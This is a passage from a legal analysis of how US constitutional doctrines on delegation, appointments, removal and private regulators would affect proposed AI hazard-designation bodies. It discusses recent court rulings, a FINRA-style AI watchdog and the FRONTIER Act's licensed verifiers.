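On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear another challenge, this one against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *RMS of Georgia v. EPA* (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*, 2026). RMS of Georgia, which trades as Choice Refrigerants, was appealing the D.C. Circuit's decision in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). The case concerned the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that also warm the climate. Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, reported it as a dispute over the agency's climate powers.

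Congress itself had decided that these gases were harmful enough to restrict. It capped their production and consumption at 60 percent of a baseline for 2024 to 2028, falling to 15 percent by 2036, and told the EPA to distribute permits, known as allowances, among companies. Choice Refrigerants objected that the Act did not explain how to divide them. The D.C. Circuit noted that Congress had modelled the Act on a Clean Air Act programme for earlier refrigerants, under which the EPA had distributed allowances by market share, and inferred that Congress expected the same method again. The court also described the distribution of allowances as a technical issue that needed little guidance.

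The petition from Choice Refrigerants (2026) also asked the justices to reconsider the intelligible principle test. They refused the case without giving reasons, and a refusal sets no precedent. Clark reported that the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented the company, called the current doctrine "broken, possibly beyond repair".

The ruling offers only indirect support for hazard designation because the EPA did not have to find that anything was dangerous. Its main lesson is that courts will interpret vague wording by looking at earlier programmes, but Congress has no earlier AI designation programme for a court to consult. An AI agency also could not fix a vague statute by publishing a careful test of its own, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by voluntarily limiting itself. The statute would therefore need to set the limits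 on an AI agency.

### What the surviving laws have in common

Courts upheld the drug law because Congress wrote several restrictions into it, and they upheld the workplace law because they found comparable restrictions in its broader language. Under both laws, an official must make a finding about danger before acting. Congress also set the penalties and limited each power to a particular subject. The people affected could eventually get court review, though the makers of Euphoria could get it only as criminal defendants.

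Expert involvement was not why courts upheld any of these laws. The Court upheld temporary drug listing even though the health secretary could no longer block it. Having an AI safety institute make the hazard finding might make designations better informed, but Congress would still have to provide the required guidance. Using an institute could also raise the question of whether its officials are accountable to anyone. Drug listing avoids that question because the health secretary is a senior official who reports to the President, but the panel that decides which preventive care US insurers must cover has faced litigation over it.

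Courts can also overturn a designation made under a valid statute. The insurer MetLife won a ruling overturning its designation as a threat to the financial system by challenging the regulators' reasoning, without showing that Congress had delegated too much power.

### How AI models differ from drugs and chemicals

The two sides in the benzene case disagreed about how many workers would die, but they agreed on measuring the concentration of benzene in the air. A laboratory can also identify a drug by its chemical structure. AI safety has no comparable measure, and a test's result depends on how the testers set it up, so a developer may dispute the choice of measure as well as the result.

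The benzene opinions suggest that this would not be fatal. Stevens wrote that OSHA could make cautious assumptions as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them, and Justice Lewis Powell added that where nobody could quantify a risk, OSHA could rely on the weight of expert opinion. But in a field as young as AI evaluation, reputable experts hold widely different views, so an agency could support almost any finding, and the test would do little to restrain the Board.

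The Board's legal position would be much weaker if it copied OSHA's cancer policy and treated every frontier model as dangerous until someone proved it safe. Stevens's opinion put the burden of showing significant risk on the agency, because agencies normally carry it and Congress had not provided otherwise. He noted that Congress had shifted the burden to industry in some other laws on toxic substances. Congress could likewise require AI developers to demonstrate safety before release, but it would have to do so expressly.

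The range of uses matters because it determines how much people lose when something is designated a hazard. A schedule I drug has no accepted medical use, so banning it sacrifices relatively little. A general-purpose model may help one user design a pathogen while thousands of others use it to write software or check a diagnosis, and those other uses would keep it from meeting the schedule I criteria. Benzene is a closer comparison because industry used it to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. OSHA limited workplace exposure and left the chemical on the market. The equivalent for AI would be to restrict who can use a dangerous capability or require safeguards around it, and to reserve full withdrawal for cases where those measures fail.

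Congress may also have to give more guidance when a model has many uses, since courts expect more of it for powers that reach the whole economy. A frontier AI law might bind only a handful of developers, far fewer than the businesses under OSHA, but an order to withdraw a model could disrupt every hospital, bank and software firm that depends on it. A developer would stress those effects, while the government would stress how few companies the law regulates. No court has decided which matters more for this kind of statute.

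AI models are also easier to alter than drugs. Traffickers needed a chemist to get around a drug listing, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools in days. If the Board designated only "Model B", a slightly altered successor would not be covered. The designation could also cover models with substantially similar capabilities, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as similar, and developers would have less notice of what the law forbids.

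The last difference is that legislators want to designate AI models before anyone has been hurt. Two of the three factors for temporary drug listing concern abuse that has already occurred, and Congress told the Attorney General to pay particular attention to actual abuse and clandestine manufacture. An AI law with the same factors would be of little use against a model that has been trained but not released. It would need factors that can be assessed in advance, such as the model's measured capabilities, the strength of its safeguards and whether the developer could recall it.

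OSHA already had deaths to reason from, although Stevens insisted that it need not wait for deaths before acting. One study had found seven more leukaemia deaths than expected among about 600 workers over 25 years, at higher exposures, and the dispute was over what that implied for lower ones. There is no such record to support a forecast of an AI catastrophe. How much this weakness matters depends partly on what Congress writes. The workplace law required OSHA to use the "best available evidence", which was one reason Stevens was lenient. In the refrigerant case, the D.C. Circuit noted that agencies have no general duty to produce empirical evidence, but it was reviewing a prediction about market disruption, which is much easier to judge than the chance of a catastrophe.

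Congress has sometimes let officials act on thin evidence but limited what they can do. Temporary drug listings expired unless the government completed the full procedure. Under the workplace law, the labor secretary must ask a federal court for an order to shut a plant, even when workers face imminent danger. Stevens took that restriction as evidence that Congress had feared giving the secretary too much power over industry. An AI law could combine both limits by allowing a short suspension on the Board's finding and requiring a court hearing if the government wanted to extend it.

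## Can the experts be independent of political control?

In the United States, government experts can reach a finding without taking instructions. But if the finding binds the public, the Constitution's rules for appointing officials require that either a Senate-confirmed official can overrule the experts or the Senate has confirmed the experts themselves. Since June 2026, Congress has probably also been unable to stop the President from firing the heads of such a body, because of the President's power to remove officials.

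### Appointment and removal

The Appointments Clause applies to officers, meaning people who exercise significant authority under federal law. The President nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. Inferior officers work under someone the Senate has confirmed, and Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint them without Senate confirmation. Under the clause, the public can tell who is responsible for a bad appointment.

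The Constitution does not explicitly address firing officers. The Supreme Court has inferred a removal power from Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to the President alone. The Court reasoned that no President can carry out the laws unaided, so the President must be able to dismiss subordinates the President no longer trusts. Congress has often tried to limit this power through "for-cause" protection, which allows dismissal only for listed faults such as neglect of duty. Officials without this protection serve "at will" and can be dismissed for any reason.

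A scientist who only gives advice is not an officer of the United States, but one who makes binding findings can be. The Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) concerned the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades medical services such as cancer screenings. Its grades were advisory until the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most health insurers to pay in full for any service graded "A" or "B". Everyone in the case agreed that the members had been officers since then.

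The members of the invented AI Testing Board would probably be officers too, even though the Board's finding only activates a duty that Congress wrote. The Task Force also only graded evidence, and Congress had written the insurers' duty. Because no one contested the point in *Braidwood*, a body that merely counted computing operations might still argue that its authority was not significant, but Congress would be unwise to rely on that argument. Litigants have even raised the Appointments Clause against FINRA, a private body that polices US stockbrokers.

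### The panel that grades preventive care

The Task Force has 16 unpaid members, including researchers, professors and practising physicians, who serve staggered four-year terms. They review the evidence on a service, publish a draft, take public comments and vote. An "A" means a high certainty of substantial net benefit, and a "B" means at least a moderate certainty of moderate net benefit. More than 40 services have one of these grades. The health secretary must give insurers at least a year before they have to cover a newly graded service.

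Braidwood Management, a wellness business that insures about 70 employees, wanted to exclude some drugs from its health plan and charge patients for other services. It argued that the panel's members were principal officers, so the Senate should have confirmed them. Congress had required the members to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". The federal appeals court agreed with Braidwood, reasoning that a panel could not be free of political pressure while a political appointee supervised it.

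The Supreme Court reversed that ruling six to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the members were inferior officers because the health secretary controlled them in two ways.

First, the secretary could dismiss panel members at will. An official who appoints someone can normally remove that person unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and the word "independent" was not clear enough. During the one-year delay, the secretary could therefore ask the panel to withdraw a grade, replace members who refused, and put the question to the new panel.

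The second was the secretary's power to review grades. Other statutes put the secretary in charge of the Public Health Service, which houses the Task Force, and Kavanaugh concluded that the secretary could declare a grade not "in effect". The secretary could also require by regulation that grades be approved before they counted. The federal vaccine committee already works that way, since its recommendations bind insurers only after the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them.

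Kavanaugh read "independent" to mean that members must not act for the universities, hospitals and professional associations they come from. Even if the word also meant independence from politicians, he added, it would protect the panel only while it formed a recommendation, and the secretary could still block the result. AI legislation could use both ideas, with conflict-of-interest rules to protect testers from the companies they test and a ban on interference by the secretary until the testers have reported.

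Braidwood also pointed out that the secretary had no power to order an "A" or "B". Kavanaugh thought the secretary might be able to get one by replacing panel members, but said it did not matter. If the panel declines to give a service a high grade, insurers may decide for themselves how to cover it, so nobody is exercising unsupervised power over them.

The arrangement nearly failed because Congress hadn't said who appointed the Task Force's members. It had only told the director of an agency inside the health department to "convene" the Task Force. The majority concluded that the secretary could appoint them by combining that 1999 law with a 1966 reorganisation plan that transferred the director's functions to the secretary. The dissenters thought Congress had never given the secretary that power. Berry and Brandt, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, call the resulting debate over how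 Congress must "vest" an appointment "unexpected". An AI statute could avoid this debate with one sentence, such as "The Secretary of Commerce shall appoint the members."

Braidwood also argued that the statute gave the Task Force too little guidance, violating the nondelegation doctrine. The trial judge rejected that claim in 2022, and the Supreme Court took up only the appointments question, so the point remains unsettled. The statute requires the panel to examine the "effectiveness, appropriateness, and cost-effectiveness" of services, but the panel defines the grades. If it lowered the standard for a "B", insurers would have to cover more services. The law would probably survive the existing test for delegation, which is lenient, but Congress would reduce the risk for an AI statute by defining the failing grade itself.

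### Patent judges and final decisions

The experts in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) were patent judges in the Commerce Department, who decide whether patents are valid. The commerce secretary appointed them and could remove them only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". No superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Supreme Court held that officials whom the Senate had not confirmed could not have this unreviewable authority.

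The Court kept the judges' job protection but let the director of the patent office, whom the Senate does confirm, review their decisions. The director does not have to review every case; having the discretion to do so is enough. *Braidwood* quotes *Arthrex* to describe the arrangement the Constitution permits, an "impartial decision by a panel of experts" followed by a decision for which "a politically accountable officer must take responsibility".

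Under the two cases, experts whom a superior can overrule are inferior officers, whether or not they have job protection. The Court has been less clear about experts whom a superior can fire but not overrule. The Harvard Law Review essay *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* similarly criticizes the Court for not explaining how the two kinds of control interact.

### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

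*Arthrex* concerned officials below the head of an agency. Congress had long protected the heads of some agencies from being fired at will too, including those of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court upheld the rule that the President could fire FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The justices reasoned then that the FTC did not exercise executive power.

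In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of those faults. She sued to get her job back. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, so the President must be able to remove its commissioners at will. A board that orders companies to withdraw AI models would be hard to distinguish from the FTC.

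The justices disagreed about whether independence produces expert government. Roberts wrote that job protection only shields officials from the President, often leaves them more dependent on Congress, and "does not deliver us to a promised land of technocratic governance". Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, gave the example of William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, who was a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Gorsuch added that policymaking by experts "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values". A board faces the same difficulty when it must decide how much risk is acceptable.

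Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that Congress and many Presidents had decided that some work should rest on "judgment, expertise, and the public good" as well as on who holds office. Her examples included nuclear energy, workplace safety and chemical hazards. She also warned that long fixed terms lose their effect once the President can cut them short.

Roberts noted that the FTC must give content to the "startlingly abstract idea" of unfair or deceptive practices. He treated that work as executive power and did not object to Congress having assigned it. Gorsuch called it legislative power. He suspected that Congress had delegated so much only because it believed the agencies would be independent. The President now controls them and could veto any bill to take the power back. Gorsuch therefore urged the Court to enforce the nondelegation doctrine more strictly.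 No other justice joined his opinion, but it suggests that he would look harder at a vague AI statute now that the President can fire whoever applies it.

The Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect inferior officers from removal. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), says the Court's reasoning raises the question of whether the President could directly fire an official whom a department head appointed. The reasoning may also affect ordinary civil servants, who would do most of an AI institute's testing. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

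### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let the President remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. The law lets a President dismiss governors only "for cause", and the Court held that Cook should first have received the evidence against her and a chance to respond. Roberts also wrote that this job protection is constitutional because the Federal Reserve continues the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which were free of presidential control.

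Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) notes that the government had conceded the constitutional question. The case was also at a preliminary stage, so the ruling tested the exception less thoroughly than a contested appeal would have, though five justices endorsed it in plain terms.

Supporters of an independent AI institute could borrow one of the Court's arguments for the Federal Reserve exception. Alexander Hamilton feared that mere suspicion of political manipulation would ruin a national bank's credit, and similar suspicion could ruin trust in a finding that a company's AI model is dangerous. But the exception rests on the history of central banking, and an AI institute has no comparable predecessor from the founding era. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a closer parallel for hazard control, is among the agencies that Sotomayor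 expects to lose their independence.

### Which designs survive

Suppose Congress gave the Board seven-year terms, protection from dismissal except for misconduct, and the power to make final findings that force a developer to withdraw a model. If the commerce secretary appointed the members, the scheme would fail under *Arthrex*. If the President appointed them with the Senate's consent, the appointments would be valid, but the job protection would almost certainly fail under *Slaughter*. Congress has several alternatives, all of which would still need to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine:

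| Design | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The institute advises and the secretary decides | Valid, and the advisers need not be officers |
| The secretary appoints the members, can fire them at will and can block their findings | Valid under *Braidwood* |
| The secretary can block findings but can fire members only for cause | Valid under *Arthrex*, though *Slaughter* puts the job protection in doubt |
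| The secretary can fire members at will but cannot block findings | Unsettled |
| The Senate confirms the members, who make final findings and serve at will | Valid |
| Protected experts investigate and report to Congress, with no binding effect | Probably valid, since Roberts said Congress may create independent agencies to assist it |

A fixed term on its own adds little independence. Task Force members have four-year terms, but the secretary may dismiss them at any time. A term mainly sets the date the job ends, and a member who hopes for reappointment has another reason to please whoever decides on it.

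Review is harder to arrange for an emergency than for a cancer screening. The health secretary has at least a year to stop a grade from taking effect, but the invented Act gives a developer 48 hours to withdraw a model. Congress could require the secretary to confirm each finding within the 48 hours, or it could let the finding take effect and allow the secretary to lift it later. The second option would probably satisfy *Arthrex* because the secretary would still have the final say.

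If a licensing law barred companies from releasing a model until the institute cleared it, the experts could stop a release by doing nothing. Kavanaugh's point that a panel's refusal to act leaves private parties free would no longer hold. It would therefore be safer to let the secretary grant clearance over the experts' objection.

Congress should also decide what happens if a court strikes down the job protection. The Supreme Court usually removes the invalid clause and leaves the agency's other powers intact. Legislators who wanted a powerful Board only because it would be independent could end up with an equally powerful one that the President controls. They could prevent this by making the Board's findings advisory if its members lose their protection.

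### Can a removable expert resist political pressure?

Critics of these designs can argue that an expert whom politicians can fire will not stop those politicians from using a designation to punish a company. The Court's reasoning supports this argument. *Braidwood* treats the threat of dismissal as a means of control because officers who want to keep their jobs tend to obey. In *Cook*, the Court worried that governors who could be fired on a pretext would vote with that in mind. The FTC now has only two commissioners, both Republicans.

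Requiring an expert finding would still make an abusive designation slower and easier to detect. If the statute allowed no designation without the Board's finding, a secretary who wanted a designation would have to persuade the members or replace them. If the secretary replaced them, the developer could show a court the original test results, the dismissals and the changed finding. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic had no such protection when the government restricted two of its models in June 2026.

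Removal power is more troubling when a President wants to protect a favoured company. A developer that the government wrongly designates has a strong incentive to sue, but nobody has the same incentive, or a clear right, to sue over a finding that the Board dropped under pressure. In *Braidwood* the Court was less concerned about a panel's decision not to act, because inaction imposes no duty on anyone, but failing to act on a dangerous AI model could lead to deaths.

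Congress can reduce this risk without limiting the power to remove officials. It could require the institute to send its test results to Congress and the secretary at the same time, so that the results are on record before anyone can be fired over them. It could also require a secretary who blocks a finding to publish the reasons.

The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present and a supermajority vote. A supermajority rule would make it harder for a President's appointees to designate a disfavoured company, but would also let a few members block a justified designation. A minimum attendance rule could even help a President who wanted no findings, since firing enough members would stop the Board from acting.

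If the trigger is a broad judgement such as "unacceptably dangerous", a new member can reverse an earlier finding and call the change a difference of opinion. A false result is harder to defend when the trigger is a score on a published test, because outside laboratories with access to the model can repeat the test and contradict it.

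## Can the expert body be a private or an international organisation?

In the United States, a private body can test AI models and recommend action, but a public official must be able to reject its findings before they bind anyone. An international panel's findings would probably need the same check. Private bodies have become more attractive since *Slaughter*, because the President can now fire the heads of a federal testing board but not the directors of a private company. But courts accept private regulators only to the extent that the government controls them.

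### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

The private nondelegation doctrine comes from two disputes about coal. Under a 1935 statute, if the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half their miners, the limit bound every member of the industry's code. Companies that stayed out of the code paid a heavy tax. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "delegation in its most obnoxious form". The Court reasoned that an official is presumably disinterested, but private producers often have interests adverse to those of their competitors.

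Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance".

Supporters of a private trigger could also cite *Currin v. Wallace* (1939). The Court upheld a law under which the government could impose tobacco inspections on a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted approved. Congress had written the rule, and the growers only decided whether it applied. Similarly, a private laboratory that found "substantial help" under the invented Act would only activate a duty Congress had already imposed. But the laboratory's role is closer to *Carter Coal*, because it would make a contestable judgement against one named company, perhaps a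 competitor of its other clients, whereas the growers voted on a uniform rule for a whole market.

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in the 2025 telephone subsidy case. Carriers must pay a percentage of their revenue into a fund that supports service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Each quarter a private nonprofit company projects the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' own revenue estimates. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set the percentage, which was 25.2 percent in early 2022.

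Consumers' Research, the group that sued, argued that the company in effect set the charge. The Court disagreed because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and writes the rules it must follow. The FCC also reviews the projections, revises them if necessary and publishes the resulting percentage. It then has 14 days to make changes before the figure is "deemed approved".

An AI law could use the same kind of deadline, which lets an agency keep control without signing every decision. A private institute could send its findings to the commerce secretary, who would have a fixed time to review and change them before they took effect. But checking whether a biology test predicts real danger is much harder than checking a sum.

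The telephone company also made no policy. The Court described it as "just doing arithmetic", and an AI tester would do much more than that. *Adkins* suggests that this would not invalidate the delegation, since proposing a coal price also takes judgement. The important point there was the commission's power to reject the proposal.

The Court also rejected the lower court's theory that a broad delegation to an agency and the agency's reliance on a private company could be unconstitutional together even if each was lawful alone. The ordinary nondelegation doctrine prevents agencies from legislating, and the private version prevents private parties from governing. A loosely worded AI trigger would therefore not become invalid merely because a private laboratory did the testing.

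Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as a separate rule. She found nothing in the Constitution's text that flatly bars delegation to private parties. A court that shared her doubt could still object on due process grounds to a company regulating its rivals, because *Carter Coal* relied partly on due process. No other justice joined her opinion, and lower courts continue to apply the doctrine.

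### Private enforcement in horseracing

In 2020 Congress put a nonprofit company, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing rules on doping and racetrack safety, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in November 2022 because the FTC lacked that power. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The appeals courts that have ruled since then have all accepted the Authority's role in writing rules.

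The appeals courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority and its contractor can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises and impose fines. An administrative law judge and then the FTC can review any penalty from scratch. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside three appeals court rulings on the law and told those courts to reconsider in light of the telephone subsidy case. Two of them then reached opposite conclusions.

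The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025) upheld the Authority's enforcement powers. No penalty becomes final until the FTC has had a chance to review it, and the court thought that the FTC could also require the Authority to get permission before each investigation. The Authority had itself proposed a rule requiring FTC approval for subpoenas and lawsuits. It also helped the government that the challengers attacked the law as a whole, because they then had to show that it could never operate lawfully. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton gave the example of a jockey filmed whipping a horse too much, where the only real issue would be the size of the penalty.

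In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the same powers in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026). Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote that review of the penalty comes too late, because by then a private company has already searched, charged and fined someone. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a vet had bought long before the ban and left in a trailer. The vet received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month suspension, and the FTC declined to review the case. Duncan compared the system to a city that let car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and issue tickets, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards.

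The Fifth Circuit also rejected the idea that the FTC could solve the problem with a rule requiring the Authority to get the FTC's permission before investigating or suing. Congress had assigned those powers to the Authority, so such a rule would rewrite the statute. An AI statute could avoid this dispute by requiring the agency to approve each inspection.

By mid-2026 the Eighth Circuit had not yet issued its new ruling. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* expects the Supreme Court to take up the question, and until it does, a private AI inspector's powers could depend on which court hears the case.

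### When later review is too late

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit considered when the government must review a private regulator's decision. FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers, writes and enforces rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA accused Alpine, a brokerage firm, of violating an earlier order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case, and Alpine said this would put it out of business.

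The court held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it without prior SEC review. It blocked any expulsion until the SEC had reviewed the case or Alpine's deadline for requesting review had passed, but let FINRA continue its hearing. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the hearing as well. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. The Sixth Circuit later cited *Alpine* as an example of how a company should challenge a private regulator, by contesting a particular action that threatens to shut it down.

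An order to withdraw an AI model is harsher than a fine but milder than an expulsion. The developer could keep selling its other products, but customers who moved to a competitor might never return, and a young company with only one model could fail. A private regulator would therefore be in a weak legal position if its withdrawal order took effect before a government official had reviewed it. A 14-day wait like the one in the telephone programme would solve this problem, but it might be too long if attackers were already using the model. In an emergency, it would be safer for the government to issue the order itself, based on the private body's evidence.

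### The proposal for a FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), industry would pay for the body, independent technical experts would sit on its board, and the federal government would oversee it. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for cyber and biological threats.

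Days later Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar regulator. According to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, and the regulator would report to the SEC. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling the Hassabis plan "thoughtful". David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, usually opposes tech regulation but preferred the idea to direct government regulation. In early September the administration was reportedly still considering it (Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026).

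Mark Thomas proposed such a body in April 2026 and later set out the most detailed design for one in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Every developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The body's staff would run safety evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, including internal deployment. A developer could appeal an adjudicated dispute to the body's board, then to a supervising agency and finally to a federal court. The supervisor would approve all of the body's rules and its budget, and could write a rule itself if the body failed to act. Thomas would build the supervisor out of CAISI, because the SEC lacks the expertise to evaluate models for cyber and biological threats.

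A private body could pay enough to hire good AI engineers, who Thomas estimates cost roughly $1 million a year. Congress does not pay civil servants that much. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the salaries. A private body would also be more independent. Its board would have slightly more independent members than industry members, and only the board could remove any of them. Thomas considers this the best protection against sudden political changes.

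That protection could weaken the body's legal position. The Fifth Circuit listed the powers that make the SEC's supervision of FINRA stronger than the FTC's supervision of the horseracing Authority, and one was the power to remove directors:

| Supervisor's power | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the horseracing Authority | Thomas's AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve rules before they take effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
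| Change the rules | Yes | Yes, since the 2022 amendment | Yes, within limits |
| Investigate and sue firms itself | Yes | No, according to the Fifth Circuit | Yes |
| Remove the private body's directors | Yes, for cause | No | No |
| Withdraw the body's role | Yes | No | Not specified |

The supervisor's power to enforce the rules itself would answer the Fifth Circuit's main objection. A power to remove directors for serious misconduct would strengthen the design further but make the expert body somewhat less independent. Even giving the supervisor all the powers the SEC has over FINRA would not guarantee that courts uphold the design, because the Fifth Circuit expressly declined to say whether FINRA is constitutional and noted that the older decisions upholding FINRA's structure dealt mostly with rulemaking.

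Pre-release testing would let a private body block a model by doing nothing, just as a government licensing institute could, and the developer would have no decision to appeal. A statute could let the developer ask the supervisor for approval after a fixed number of days.

### Do private regulators need officers?

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free-market causes, opposes the FINRA model altogether. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law without any properly appointed officers, and that an AI version would have the same defect. In Morgan's words, "the presidency can't be privatized". The foundation made the argument in a 2026 brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

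The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim about the horseracing Authority. Under the Supreme Court's 1995 decision in *Lebron*, a corporation is part of the government if the government creates it by special law to pursue governmental objectives and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the racing law, and its own committee selects the directors. The court therefore treated the Authority as private and held that the Appointments Clause did not apply.

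Critics reply that this makes the clause easy to evade. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the test should be whether someone holds significant federal power, whoever employs them. The Justice Department's legal advisers took a similar view in 2007. The Fifth Circuit answered that it had to follow *Lebron*, and that the private nondelegation doctrine already stops Congress from handing unsupervised power to a company.

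If the government appoints the directors of an AI body that Congress created, the body is probably part of the government, and its directors need valid appointments under *Braidwood* and *Arthrex*. If the directors choose their own successors, the body is probably private, and a government agency must control what it does. Thomas's design follows the private model by giving the supervisor only a veto over new directors. But Congress might have to name the first directors in the statute, and a challenger could cite that to argue that the government created the body.

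### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give private experts a narrower role. It would require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The duty would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

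The verifier would decide whether the developer's safety measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This kind of trigger leaves the most to judgement. Each verifier would also propose its own tests and methods when applying for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

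The verifier's conclusion would not itself restrict the model, however. The procedure has several steps:

1. The verifier sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, listing any weaknesses and recommended corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is adequate.
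4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a response that includes the verifier's opinion.

If new information undermines an earlier favourable report, the verifier must submit a supplemental report within seven days. If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and only the secretary can issue an emergency order. The verifier may also refer violations of the verification rules to the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, who can sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day.

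This arrangement looks much more like *Adkins* than *Carter Coal*. The official who receives a referral can decline to act, and an under secretary can order another assessment to check the verifier's findings. The under secretary also licenses verifiers and must revoke a licence on certain findings, such as that the verifier is no longer independent of the industry.

Two provisions could still cause legal problems. The developer must give the verifier access to its records, staff and systems on request. The Fifth Circuit might see this as a private search without the government's approval, although the verifier has no subpoena power and only public officials can sue a developer that refuses. The bill also requires the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase may concern only verifiers, but if the rules forced developers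 to adopt whatever corrections a verifier recommended, the verifier would be making binding decisions. The department could avoid this by reviewing each recommendation before enforcing it.

The bill's incentives may also affect which dangers a verifier reports to the secretary. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. It would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. These terms favour over-reporting, but the verifier's wish to keep a client that chose it favours under-reporting. The secretary's power to reject referrals guards against over-reporting but does not help when a verifier fails to report a danger.

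State courts can be stricter about private standards. In *Protz*, Pennsylvania's highest court struck down a law that relied on the latest edition of a medical association's guides.

### Findings by an international panel

The closest American precedent for an international AI panel concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, which the United States has ratified, required developed countries to stop producing the pesticide by 2005, except for critical uses that the treaty's members approved. The Clean Air Act let the EPA grant exemptions consistent with the treaty. The members then adopted decisions on how much each country could use and on drawing down existing stocks first.

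The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for allowing more new production than those decisions permitted. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that the decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress had approved the treaty's text, but the members made the decisions afterwards. Countries could enforce them only through international negotiations.

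The court also gave a constitutional reason for reading the statute this way. If the decisions were binding law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The court's reading avoided that outcome, so it did not have to rule on a statute that expressly made an international decision binding.

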